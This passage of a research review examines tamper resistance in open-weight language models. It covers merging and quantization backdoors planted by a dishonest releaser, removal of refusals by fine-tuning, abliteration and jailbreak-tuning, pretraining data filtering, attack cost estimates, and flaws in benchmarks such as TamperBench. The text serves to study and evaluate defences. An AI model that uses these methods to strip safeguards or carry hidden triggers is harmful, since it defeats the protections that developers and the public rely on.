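Merging can also pass on one model's misalignment along with its skills, as Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found in work cited by Casper and colleagues. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a deliberate attack of this kind, in which the attacker publishes a model that refuses harmful requests until somebody merges it. Across nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful answers up to 85.4% of the time.

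### Should one definition cover both kinds of attacker?

In most research on tampering, the person who changes the model wants it to be harmful. In the attacks that exploit quantization and merging, the person who makes the final change wants a smaller or better model, and the attacker is whoever released the original. A definition of tampering based on either the component changed or the effect of the change would therefore classify the victim as the tamperer.

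Published lists of tampering methods already mix attacks by a dishonest releaser with the effects of ordinary quantization. For quantization, Casper and colleagues cite Egashira and colleagues' 2024 paper, which is about a dishonest releaser, alongside Chen and colleagues' study, which is mainly about ordinary quantization.

Quantizing a model and measuring what it does can show both whether a safeguard survives and whether a hidden behaviour planted by the developer appears. But a claim of tamper resistance is useful only if the developer is honest, and a developer who has planted a hidden behaviour would make the claim anyway. In that case, the user has to test the copy they will actually run. It therefore seems better to keep "tampering" for changes that defeat a developer's safeguard and to call a behaviour the developer planted a "backdoor". Egashira and colleagues use "backdoor" in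 their 2025 paper, with quantization as the trigger.

When a routine step removes a real safeguard, intent matters no more than it does with a harmless fine-tune. Casper and colleagues want safeguards to hold against "malicious or negligent downstream use". But intent does affect which copy people use. In Kadadekar's tests, the 1-billion-parameter Llama's refusal fell by 68 points under GPTQ but changed by less than 3 in Q4_K_M. An ordinary user would probably take a popular copy, while a malicious one could try several and keep the one that refuses least.

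Quantization mainly removes refusals by accident, because a malicious user has more dependable ways to remove them, such as abliteration. With unlearning, quantization is a plausible attack as well as a source of accidents, because it may restore the removed knowledge without any training data. A developer can avoid part of the problem by releasing the model at low precision, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because tests of the released file then include the effects of rounding the weights to that precision.

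## What if the model never learned the harmful knowledge?

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to add the knowledge, and most of the changes that stop a model from refusing can't do that. A model gives harmful help only if it knows the answer and also gives it:

P(help) = P(knows) × P(answers, if it knows)

Abliteration, prefilling and repeated sampling raise the second factor. If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, however rarely the model refuses. To raise the first factor, an attacker needs training data, documents to put in the prompt, or a tool such as a web browser. So which attacks matter most depends on the safeguard.

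### Filtering the training data

The main test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's training data unfiltered and filtered the others' with a keyword list, either alone or followed by a classifier. To make the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and kept 6,178 terms. On labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. They preferred removing too much to removing too little. They gave the models no refusal training, so abliteration would have had nothing to remove.

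Testing whether a model lacked the harmful knowledge was difficult, because always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions of the test. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
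| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general ability) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model scores ten points above the level of guessing (25%) on the first test and at that level on the second, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the first test's questions still contain clues.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Two runs updated all the weights and two trained a LoRA adapter. They report that the models showed substantial resistance throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite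 the same amount of training as the most it takes to recover the lost performance, which makes the result sound less impressive.

The filtered models learned no hazardous biology from fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models and not just suppressed.

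O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. It didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' scores. *DETER* (2026) tests using the excluded text in periodic updates during pretraining that suppress the subject, to make it harder to learn later.

### Doubts about filtering

Rosati and colleagues question whether filtering causes this resistance. They rescaled the attention weights of the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in a way that leaves every output unchanged. They then trained the models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates.

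| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers allow for such changes.

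That goes further than the experiment supports. The attack was short, each figure averages only three runs, and the rescaled model was still six points behind on new questions. An attacker could also look for a rescaling that speeds up the unfiltered model, so comparing its original form with a rescaled model isn't quite fair. But the result does show that the number of steps an attack takes on the released file is no guarantee, since an easy change to the file can reduce it.

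Models trained on biological sequences instead of text give less reason for optimism. The developers of Evo 2, which predicts DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), published by Scale Labs, tested the 7-billion-parameter version and reported that fine-tuning recovered the excluded knowledge quickly in some cases. Some of the relevant signals may already have been in the model's activations before fine-tuning, where a simple linear probe could read them.

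Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins hurt performance on them more in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even for the largest model.

Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of SafeLM, whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, which a model can learn from almost any text.

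### Is supplying documents tampering?

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning followed by the same test with the abstract in the prompt.

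Supplying a document isn't tampering under most published definitions, but it is part of the threat surface, and whether a test has to include it depends on what the developer claims. If a model answers perfectly from a document, it can still be true that the model doesn't know the hazardous biology, but not that it can't help with it. If the developer relies on circuit breaking to control what the model does with documents, the combined attack has to count whichever claim the developer makes, because its first half is ordinary fine-tuning.

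O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is weaker for tasks that require skill as well as the text, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A search tool also means the user doesn't have to know which document to look for.

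The same behaviour can help a company that hosts its model. The company could train the model without the hazardous material and give trusted users access to a database that contains it. Nobody can enforce that arrangement on a model people have downloaded.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has millions of dollars to spend on computing and can train gpt-oss further, but can't build a model like it from scratch. The attack used reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model's better answers.

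*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that rewarding the model for compliance reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without harming its general ability. OpenAI then trained for each subject separately.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Public, internal and synthetic biology data | 264 hacking challenges |
| Tools | Web browser | Terminal and web browser |
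| Main comparison models | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking, o3 | o3 |
| Result | Generally above the open models, mostly below o3 | Below o3 throughout |

o3 was a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability, its threshold for giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In simulated computer networks, no model completed a single attack without hints.

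OpenAI attributes most of the gain in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model had never refused and the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. If OpenAI had tested the fine-tuned model without tools, it would have missed much of what an attacker could get in biology.

The study concludes that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either subject, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The refusals failed almost completely. OpenAI argued that the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without them, which is a different claim from saying that it resists tampering.

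Gpt-oss is also not a good example of a model that never learned the harmful knowledge. OpenAI had halved several of its biology datasets, so it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well in biology. OpenAI suggests that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing data. But it seems more likely that the filtering removed too little to matter, and OpenAI acknowledges that further pretraining on the removed documents might have produced a stronger model. It also says the study may have underestimated the worst case because the training data was limited and the tools were simple. However, OpenAI did not fine-tune any of the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

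The usual practice at the time was to report how often the released model refuses, which is little help in judging what someone could turn it into. Tse and colleagues now say developers must test a model's capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning before releasing it openly. Their reason is that a developer is in effect releasing every variant others could make from the model.

In preliminary cybersecurity tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, switched off the external safeguards on the closed American models it used for comparison. This shows what a closed model can already do, but testers would have to train an open model further to find out what capabilities someone could add to it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released its Inkling models, recommends staged releases and research into separating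 dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

### What removal costs

One author roughly estimates that undoing *Deep Ignorance* with ten thousand steps would cost about $200. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about $50 for a single run. The difference may come from how each reads the original paper, which reports that the attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. That is 34 processor-hours, or $170 at $5 an hour, and Maiwald and colleagues take that total to cover all four runs.

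A standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, supports the lower figure:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about ten hours' work for one processor. Both estimates are for the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. If the models were still resistant when it ended, full recovery would take more compute.

The analysis behind the $200 estimate also covers how much removal would have to cost today to stay above $10,000 for three years. If costs fall by a factor of f each year, that amount is $10,000 × f³. Hardware improvements alone give f = 1.4. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year, which brings f to 4.2.

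| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | About $27,000 | 137 |
| 4.2-fold | About $740,000 | 3,700 |

The second row is less certain than the first because the threefold figure describes training a model to a given level, and nobody has shown that the same rate applies to fine-tuning a particular released model. The author presents these as rough calculations and warns that algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

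Larger models may be more expensive to attack. Suppose the cost C grows with the number of parameters N as

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the known cost for a model of size N₀. When Maiwald and colleagues went from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, a twentyfold increase, the computation needed for recovery rose between 32 and 83 times. That puts k at roughly 1.2 to 1.5. If the same held for language models, an attack that costs $200 at 7 billion parameters would cost about $50,000 to $200,000 at 700 billion. This is a long way to extrapolate from protein models that the team trained only once at each size. Part of the rise came from larger models needing a greater share of their original training tokens to recover, and Maiwald and colleagues note that earlier work on GPT-2 language models had found otherwise.

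Good training data may cost more than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions, which would lower the cost, but truly dangerous material would be harder to collect than this fairly harmless substitute. For protein models, most of the relevant data is already public. A $10,000 computing bill is unlikely to stop someone who can afford the laboratory work to make a pathogen.

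Nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model without it. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3.1 × 10²² operations to train each model. At the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that comes to roughly $100,000, so no safeguard on a model of this size could make an attacker spend the $740,000 in the table. The largest version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, cost an estimated $10 million to train. If costs fell 4.2-fold a year, the same training would cost about $135,000 after three years and $32,000 after four.

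The upper limit on how much training an attacker needs is probably lower. Most pretraining data has nothing to do with the attacker's purpose, and an attacker who starts from the released model only has to train it on the part that does. An equally capable model without the safeguard may also be available already, in which case the attacker doesn't need to train anything. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered version of their model for other researchers to use.

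## How does a benchmark's choice of attacks shape its result?

A benchmark's result can depend more on the attack than on the defence. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called Booster on the model Qwen3-8B. Under a weak fine-tuning attack, Booster cut the model's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, the harmfulness score was still 0.82 or above with every defence they had tuned.

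### A weak attack and a full one

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks in its KDD 2026 conference version. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model. For each of these, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials per model, or 6,720 training runs, and a search program used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for the next. To preserve utility, they considered only trials in which the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at most 10%, and took the most harmful result. Its harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 for every model, with or without a defence.

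The weakened attack was limited to 64 training steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. Over 64 steps, the model sees about 10 harmful examples out of 512 if each step uses 8 examples, or about 82 out of 4,096 if each step uses 64. One of the benchmark's ordinary attacks, by contrast, trains an adapter on only harmful examples for up to 512 steps.

Booster simulates a small step of harmful training and teaches the model to learn less from it. This may be enough when an attack contains only a few dozen harmful examples. If a company briefly fine-tunes a model on customer records and a few of them are harmful, its training resembles such an attack, and Booster might well protect it. But protection against small attacks would not show that Booster can stop someone who wants to remove the model's refusals and is willing to train for longer.

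A tester who ran only the weak attack would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Testers usually check an attack by running it on an undefended model, and here the undefended model reached 0.56, so the attack clearly worked. But this check only shows that an attack does some damage, not that it is close to the worst an attacker could do.

Hossain and colleagues repeated tests from the original papers to try to rule out the possibility that the defences failed under the full attack because they had been rebuilt badly. T-Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe while its safety-relevant layers are disturbed, held harmful answers to 7% when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, compared with the roughly 15% its developers had reported. SDD, another defence, teaches a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that harmful training damages its general ability.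 It did little at its published learning rate, but withstood fine-tuning on 10 examples after Hossain and colleagues raised the rate 40-fold.

They could also tune a defence's settings with the same kind of search they used for attacks, aiming for the lowest harmfulness after an attack. That gives a defence a better chance than running it once at its default settings. The comparison is less fair to TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning. This experiment used the version of TAR from T-Vaccine's code, which simulates an attacker who takes one training step, whereas the original simulates 64.

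### What the nine attacks change

Two of the fine-tuning attacks use harmless book text, one updating all the weights and the other training a LoRA adapter. Two more do the same with 64 harmful examples. A fifth updates all the weights on harmful examples translated into French, because earlier work found that training in one language can weaken refusals in others.

The remaining three attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning. They train an adapter on 5,000 examples, 2% of which pair a harmful request in a jailbreak-style framing with a compliant answer. Researchers devised these attacks to get past the filters on companies' fine-tuning services. Someone with the weights doesn't face those filters, but jailbreak-tuning was still usually the most damaging of the nine attacks.

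The ninth attack leaves the weights alone and optimises a few extra vectors attached to the request.

| Component | Do the nine attacks change it? |
|---|---|
| All the weights, by fine-tuning | Yes, in three attacks |
| Adapters | Yes, in five attacks |
| Input embeddings | Yes, in one attack |
| Chat template | Partly: the search tries three formats |
| Refusal direction | No |
| Weights, by pruning or merging | No |
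| Numerical precision (quantization) | No |
| Decoding rule or prefilled answer | No |
| Tokenizer | No |

The paper lists removal of the refusal direction among the types of attack that TamperBench implements, but the published results come from nine attacks that do not include it. In May 2026, Hossain and colleagues' public page for the toolkit listed fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning, embedding attacks "and others". The page did not mention refusal removal, so it is unclear whether the software now includes it. It also did not mention quantization, decoding rules or tokenizer edits.

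Other researchers can add attacks to TamperBench, but its design suits some better than others. Each attack loads a model, changes it and saves the changed copy. A separate evaluation then generates answers and scores them. Quantization fits this design easily, and so does removing the refusal direction, since that edit can be made in the weights. A new decoding rule or a prefilled answer doesn't change the model, so a researcher would probably have to write it as a new evaluation.

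The omissions favour some defences over others. ReFAT, one of the defences in the benchmark, trains a model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing. None of the nine attacks removes that direction, so the benchmark doesn't measure the protection ReFAT was meant to provide. A defence aimed at fine-tuning keeps its score even if abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, defeats it.

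The nine attacks also had unequal chances to succeed. In the benchmark's February 2026 version, the embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But it ran at one fixed setting taken from earlier work, because a single run took about three hours on a fast processor, roughly as long as all 40 trials of a fine-tuning attack. The embedding attack was therefore tuned far less, so its result is only weak evidence that embedding attacks do less harm than fine-tuning.

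The amount of training data also affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues gave the harmful LoRA attack 3,000 examples instead of 64, its best score on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70, although the larger dataset may also have damaged the model's ability more. Jailbreak-tuning used about 100 harmful examples and nearly 5,000 harmless ones, so the size of its dataset could explain part of its lead over the other attacks.

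### The mean and the maximum

Suppose a developer runs 28 attacks on a model that scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, the level of guessing. After 25 of the attacks it still scores 25%, and after the other three it scores 60%. The mean is

(25 × 25% + 3 × 60%) / 28 = 28.75%

and the maximum is 60%. A reader who sees only the mean will probably conclude that the defence held. Twelve of the 28 attacks would have to succeed before the mean reached even 40%.

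An attacker who tried the 28 attacks in random order would need 7.25 tries on average to find one of the three that work, while someone who had read the paper would start with one of those three.

A developer can also add attacks that fail, which lowers the mean without improving the model. With 28 more failed attacks, the mean drops to about 26.9%, while the maximum stays at 60%. A tester can do this by accident by varying the settings of one unsuccessful attack many times.

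Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks used to test TAR relied on the same dataset with different settings. The other eight were spread over three more datasets. The two LoRA attacks, which broke the defence, together made up only about 7% of the average.

Qi and colleagues suggest that an average should at least account for clusters of similar attacks. Suppose that 26 full fine-tuning attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two LoRA attacks raise it to 60%. The plain mean is 27.5%. If full fine-tuning and LoRA each count for half, it is 42.5%. There is no agreed list of attacks to sample from, so neither weighting is the natural one. Qi and colleagues therefore want security claims to emphasise the worst case.

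TamperBench's results for Triplet show how a defence's effect on the average attack can differ from its effect on the worst case. Triplet trains a model to keep its activations on harmful text far from those on harmless text. In the February version of the TamperBench paper, it cut the average score across malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.77 to 0.52, but cut the worst-case score by only 0.01. At an ICLR workshop in 2026, Hossain and colleagues still described Triplet as "often the most robust" defence. That description is fair if it refers to how many attacks Triplet weakens, but the defence would barely hinder an attacker who can try all nine attacks.

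Hossain and colleagues report the average because they think it reflects how much computation an attacker might use before finding something that works. The average is useful for that if the worst case is reported alongside it. But the worst case can only rise as testers add attacks and trials, so it means little unless they also report how many they ran. A worst case of 0.60 after five trials may be less reassuring than one of 0.70 after 500.

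### The utility constraint

When Hossain and colleagues removed the utility constraint in the February version, full fine-tuning gave the ReFAT model a high harmfulness score but reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 40% to zero. StrongREJECT doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a model this damaged can still score high on it. The utility constraint excludes many such cases.

The constraint applies only to damage done by the attack. Hossain and colleagues compare each attacked model with the same model before the attack, when any defence is already in place. TAR lowered harmfulness under attack compared with the undefended Llama 3, but the TAR-defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing yields about 10%. Much of TAR's apparent gain may be due to the model being less capable.

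Part of that drop came from the format of the answers. In the February version, the TAR model scored 16% and left out the required letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model judged the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%, still well below the 40% or more that the other defended models reached.

The 10% limit on performance loss also affects the result. Relaxing it to 20% raised harmfulness scores by at least 0.10 points for three Qwen3 models and for the Triplet version of Llama 3, because the tighter limit had excluded stronger attacks on those models. Whether a benchmark should exclude such attacks depends on what the attacker wants, since someone who needs help with one task may accept a model that is 15% worse overall.

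An average over many subjects can also be misleading about one of them. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including biology. Suppose they count equally and the model was equally good at all of them before the attack. An attack that halves its accuracy in four subjects but leaves biology intact lowers the total by 14%, so the benchmark discards it. The benchmark keeps an attack that reduces only biology accuracy to zero, because the total falls by 7%, although the resulting model would be useless for making a biological weapon. A tester concerned about biological weapons would do better to measure harmless biology separately.

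MMLU-Pro scores are a reasonable proxy for some other abilities. Across 16 attacked copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its base version, changes in MMLU-Pro scores closely tracked changes in instruction following and simple programming, but only loosely those in mathematics.

Measurement error is a further problem with so tight a limit. In the February version, Hossain and colleagues used 140 questions from MMLU-Pro to save computation. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error on 140 questions is

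√(0.45 × 0.55 / 140) ≈ 4.2 percentage points

and the permitted fall is 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error in the difference, but chance could still decide whether a borderline run counts.

The constraint can make a fragile model look resistant, because few successful attacks will pass the filter if almost any fine-tuning removes much of the model's ability. Self-destructive defences are designed to cause this loss when a model is trained on harmful data, which is a legitimate form of protection as long as harmless fine-tuning leaves the model intact. Models protected with SDD lost ability as intended after training on 50 or 100 harmful examples. To distinguish such a defence from general fragility, a tester also has to measure how much ability the model loses under harmless fine-tuning.

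A damaged model can still be useful to an attacker. Zhao and colleagues used a small unsafe model to steer a much more capable one, and Struppek and colleagues had an abliterated model write the openings for their prefill attacks. A model that fails the utility constraint might still do either job.

### The whole run or only its end

Dahlgren and Muhamed's TamperTest handles lost ability differently. Its score is the integral of safety times capability over a 500-step attack. The published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358, so they are evidently averages over the run.

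The table shows three invented models, each with a capability of 0.6 throughout. Safety is 0.75 (equivalent to guessing on WMDP-Bio) while the safeguard holds and 0.35 when it fails, so capability times safety is either 0.45 or 0.21. The last column is the average value of the curve formed by joining the six measurements with straight lines.

| Safeguard | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average over the run |
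|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails late | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.426 |
| Fails early | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.234 |
| Fails briefly | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.402 |

The average clearly separates the first two models, which a test at step 500 would score the same. That test would also miss the third model's failure. The failure barely changes the average, but an attacker who saved a copy at step 200 would have the model they wanted. Dahlgren and Muhamed did find that safety and capability often rose and fell during an attack, sometimes with temporary recoveries. For a security claim, it would therefore be worth reporting both the integral and the lowest safety at any step where the model is still capable.

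A safe but broken model can also have the same product as a capable but dangerous one. Safety of 0.9 with capability of 0.2 gives 0.18, and so does safety of 0.3 with capability of 0.6, but only the second model is much use to an attacker. The integral combines how well a model serves honest users with how well it resists attackers. Developers can reasonably want both, but the combined score doesn't measure tamper resistance alone.

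TAR came last of the eleven models because its average capability was only 0.144, even though its average safety, 0.917, was the highest figure Dahlgren and Muhamed mention. (They give its overall score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another.) Both figures are suspicious. Safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. A model that lacked the knowledge but still picked an option should do better than that. Most likely TAR often failed to give a usable answer, which would fit the strings of unrelated words that Qi and colleagues got from its second release.

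TAR looks better than the undefended Llama 3 in TamperBench if a reader compares only harmfulness, but it looks worse than every other model in TamperTest. Both benchmarks show that TAR lost a great deal of ability, but they differ in whether that loss counts against its score.

Small differences in the integral mean little. The best-scoring defence, latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B, got 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Dahlgren and Muhamed say the defence outperforms the baseline, but changing the attack's batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times the gap. The two models also started from different versions of Llama.

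The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain this. But their measure of safety is the error rate on biology questions, so a model that knows little hazardous biology scores as safe even if nobody tried to protect it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's four attacks all update every weight, using the same learning rate and number of steps. They differ only in the training data: biology text, biology conversations, hazardous papers, or harmless text followed by hazardous text. Model rankings were fairly stable across the four attacks, and Dahlgren and Muhamed take this as a sign that the integral captures something intrinsic to each model. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the rankings hold across datasets for one training method.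 They did not test an attack that trains a LoRA adapter, although earlier work had shown that such an attack breaks TAR.

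## Can a few attacks stand in for all the others?

A few attacks can stand in for some of the others, but not all. Short fine-tuning runs give a rough upper limit on what new prompts can get out of a model that has unlearned a subject. They are much weaker evidence about abliteration, especially if the developer trained the model to resist fine-tuning. The largest comparison of attacks so far, by Che and colleagues, did not include quantization, decoding rules or tokenizer changes.

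### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions during each training run and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each one and measured how much each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

Two of the prompt attacks used gradients to choose tokens, one used the model's token probabilities, one had another language model write and revise the text, and one was handwritten. Each attack had to use the same change for every question. An attack tailored to each question could succeed by forcing a particular answer, which wouldn't show that the model knew the answer.

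The table shows five of the methods, with the best version of each. The original model scored 70%. The unlearning score is 0 for the original model and 1 for a model that can only guess on hazardous biology but has lost nothing else. ELM trains a model to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the subject.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
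| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

TAR held up best, but its low unlearning score reflects how badly the model wrote after the treatment. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning easily undoes the other methods within 16 steps, but four of the nine fine-tuning set-ups in their appendix lasted 25 or 50 steps. Still, a single step was often enough. One update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

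### What the three components mean

The results form a table with 65 rows, one for each model, and 11 columns, one for each attack. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to measure how much of it is repetition. Suppose one attack raises the scores of four models by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and another raises them by 3, 6, 9 and 12. The second increase is always 1.5 times the first, so one number per model is enough to reconstruct both columns, and a single component explains all the variation.

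With three components, the reconstruction is

increase(i, j) ≈ average(j) + s₁(i)v₁(j) + s₂(i)v₂(j) + s₃(i)v₃(j)

where i is the model and j is the attack. Each model gets three numbers, s₁ to s₃, in place of eleven results, and the v's describe how strongly each attack follows each pattern. Three components explained 89% of the variation. The first mainly separated the two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers from the other nine attacks.

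A model that is weak to one attack is often weak to others. The five prompt attacks were the most alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text behaved much like the prompt attacks that use no gradients. The two stronger fine-tuning attacks, LoRA and full fine-tuning, resembled each other less than the prompt attacks resembled the attacks on activations.

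A component is a blend of all eleven attacks, so a tester can't run three components instead of eleven attacks. The 89% can also hide an unusual attack. If ten attacks each vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an eleventh varies independently with one of 5 points, the eleventh accounts for only

5² / (10 × 10² + 5²) ≈ 2.4%

of the variation. Three components could explain 89% of the total and still be useless for predicting that attack.

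Che and colleagues also weighted each model by its unlearning score, which keeps broken models from dominating the analysis. But the best TAR version gets only about a tenth of the weight of the best circuit-breaking version, so the pattern mostly describes methods that fine-tuning defeats.

### Predicting an attack and setting a limit on it

One attack can stand in for another in two ways. It can predict which models the other attack will damage most, or it can do at least as much damage and so give an upper limit on the other's effect. Fine-tuning worked better as an upper limit than as a predictor. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

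The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The five exceptions matter more than the single exception in the first test, because a stand-in is meant to cover attacks the tester doesn't have.

Even when the limit holds, it can be far above the true figure. For circuit breaking, the best prompt attack reached 28% and the best tampering attack 66%. Someone who used the second figure to assess a hosted model would greatly overestimate the danger from prompts, though an attacker can reach 66% if the model is open-weight.

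Che and colleagues estimated each model's result under the worst prompt attack from its results under a few other attacks. They held out one unlearning method at a time, treating its models as new. With four attacks as inputs, including tampering attacks raised the measure of fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Including them did not consistently help predict results under the average prompt attack. Success on WMDP-Bio was also a poor guide to results on a separate biology test from the Institute, so a few attacks that predict the results of others on one task may not predict results on other tasks.

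The results were less clear in a smaller experiment on refusal, in which Che and colleagues attacked nine public versions of the same Llama model. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can produce at most eight components, so the high percentage is less impressive. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, but it did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The fine-tuning runs lasted only 2 to 16 steps, and longer ones might have done better.

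All of this evidence comes from versions of one base model, and 64 of the 65 unlearned versions come from eight training runs. The eleven attacks did not include abliteration, merging or prefilled answers.

### Does fine-tuning cover every weight edit?

One theoretical argument supports testing only fine-tuning. Let θ be the released weights and θ* any version edited by abliteration, pruning, merging or rounding. The difference Δ = θ* − θ is an ordinary weight update, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. A model that stayed safe under every possible fine-tune would therefore stay safe after those edits too.

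The argument is sound, but no tester can try every possible fine-tune. Each test follows one path through the weights, and each step depends on the slope of the attacker's loss at the current weights. Whether the path reaches θ* depends on the training data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. A tester can therefore miss harmful weights even when they are close to the released ones.

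A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker's loss is

L(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(20(w − 0.5)))

The released model has w = 0, where the loss is almost 1. The attack succeeds near w = 1, where the loss is almost 0. At w = 0 the slope is about −0.0009, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves w by 0.00009. After 500 steps w is about 0.12 and the loss is still above 0.999, which looks like strong resistance. Shortly after step 550 the loss drops almost to zero. Someone who could work out by other means that w = 1 is harmful could set w to 1 in one edit, without training.

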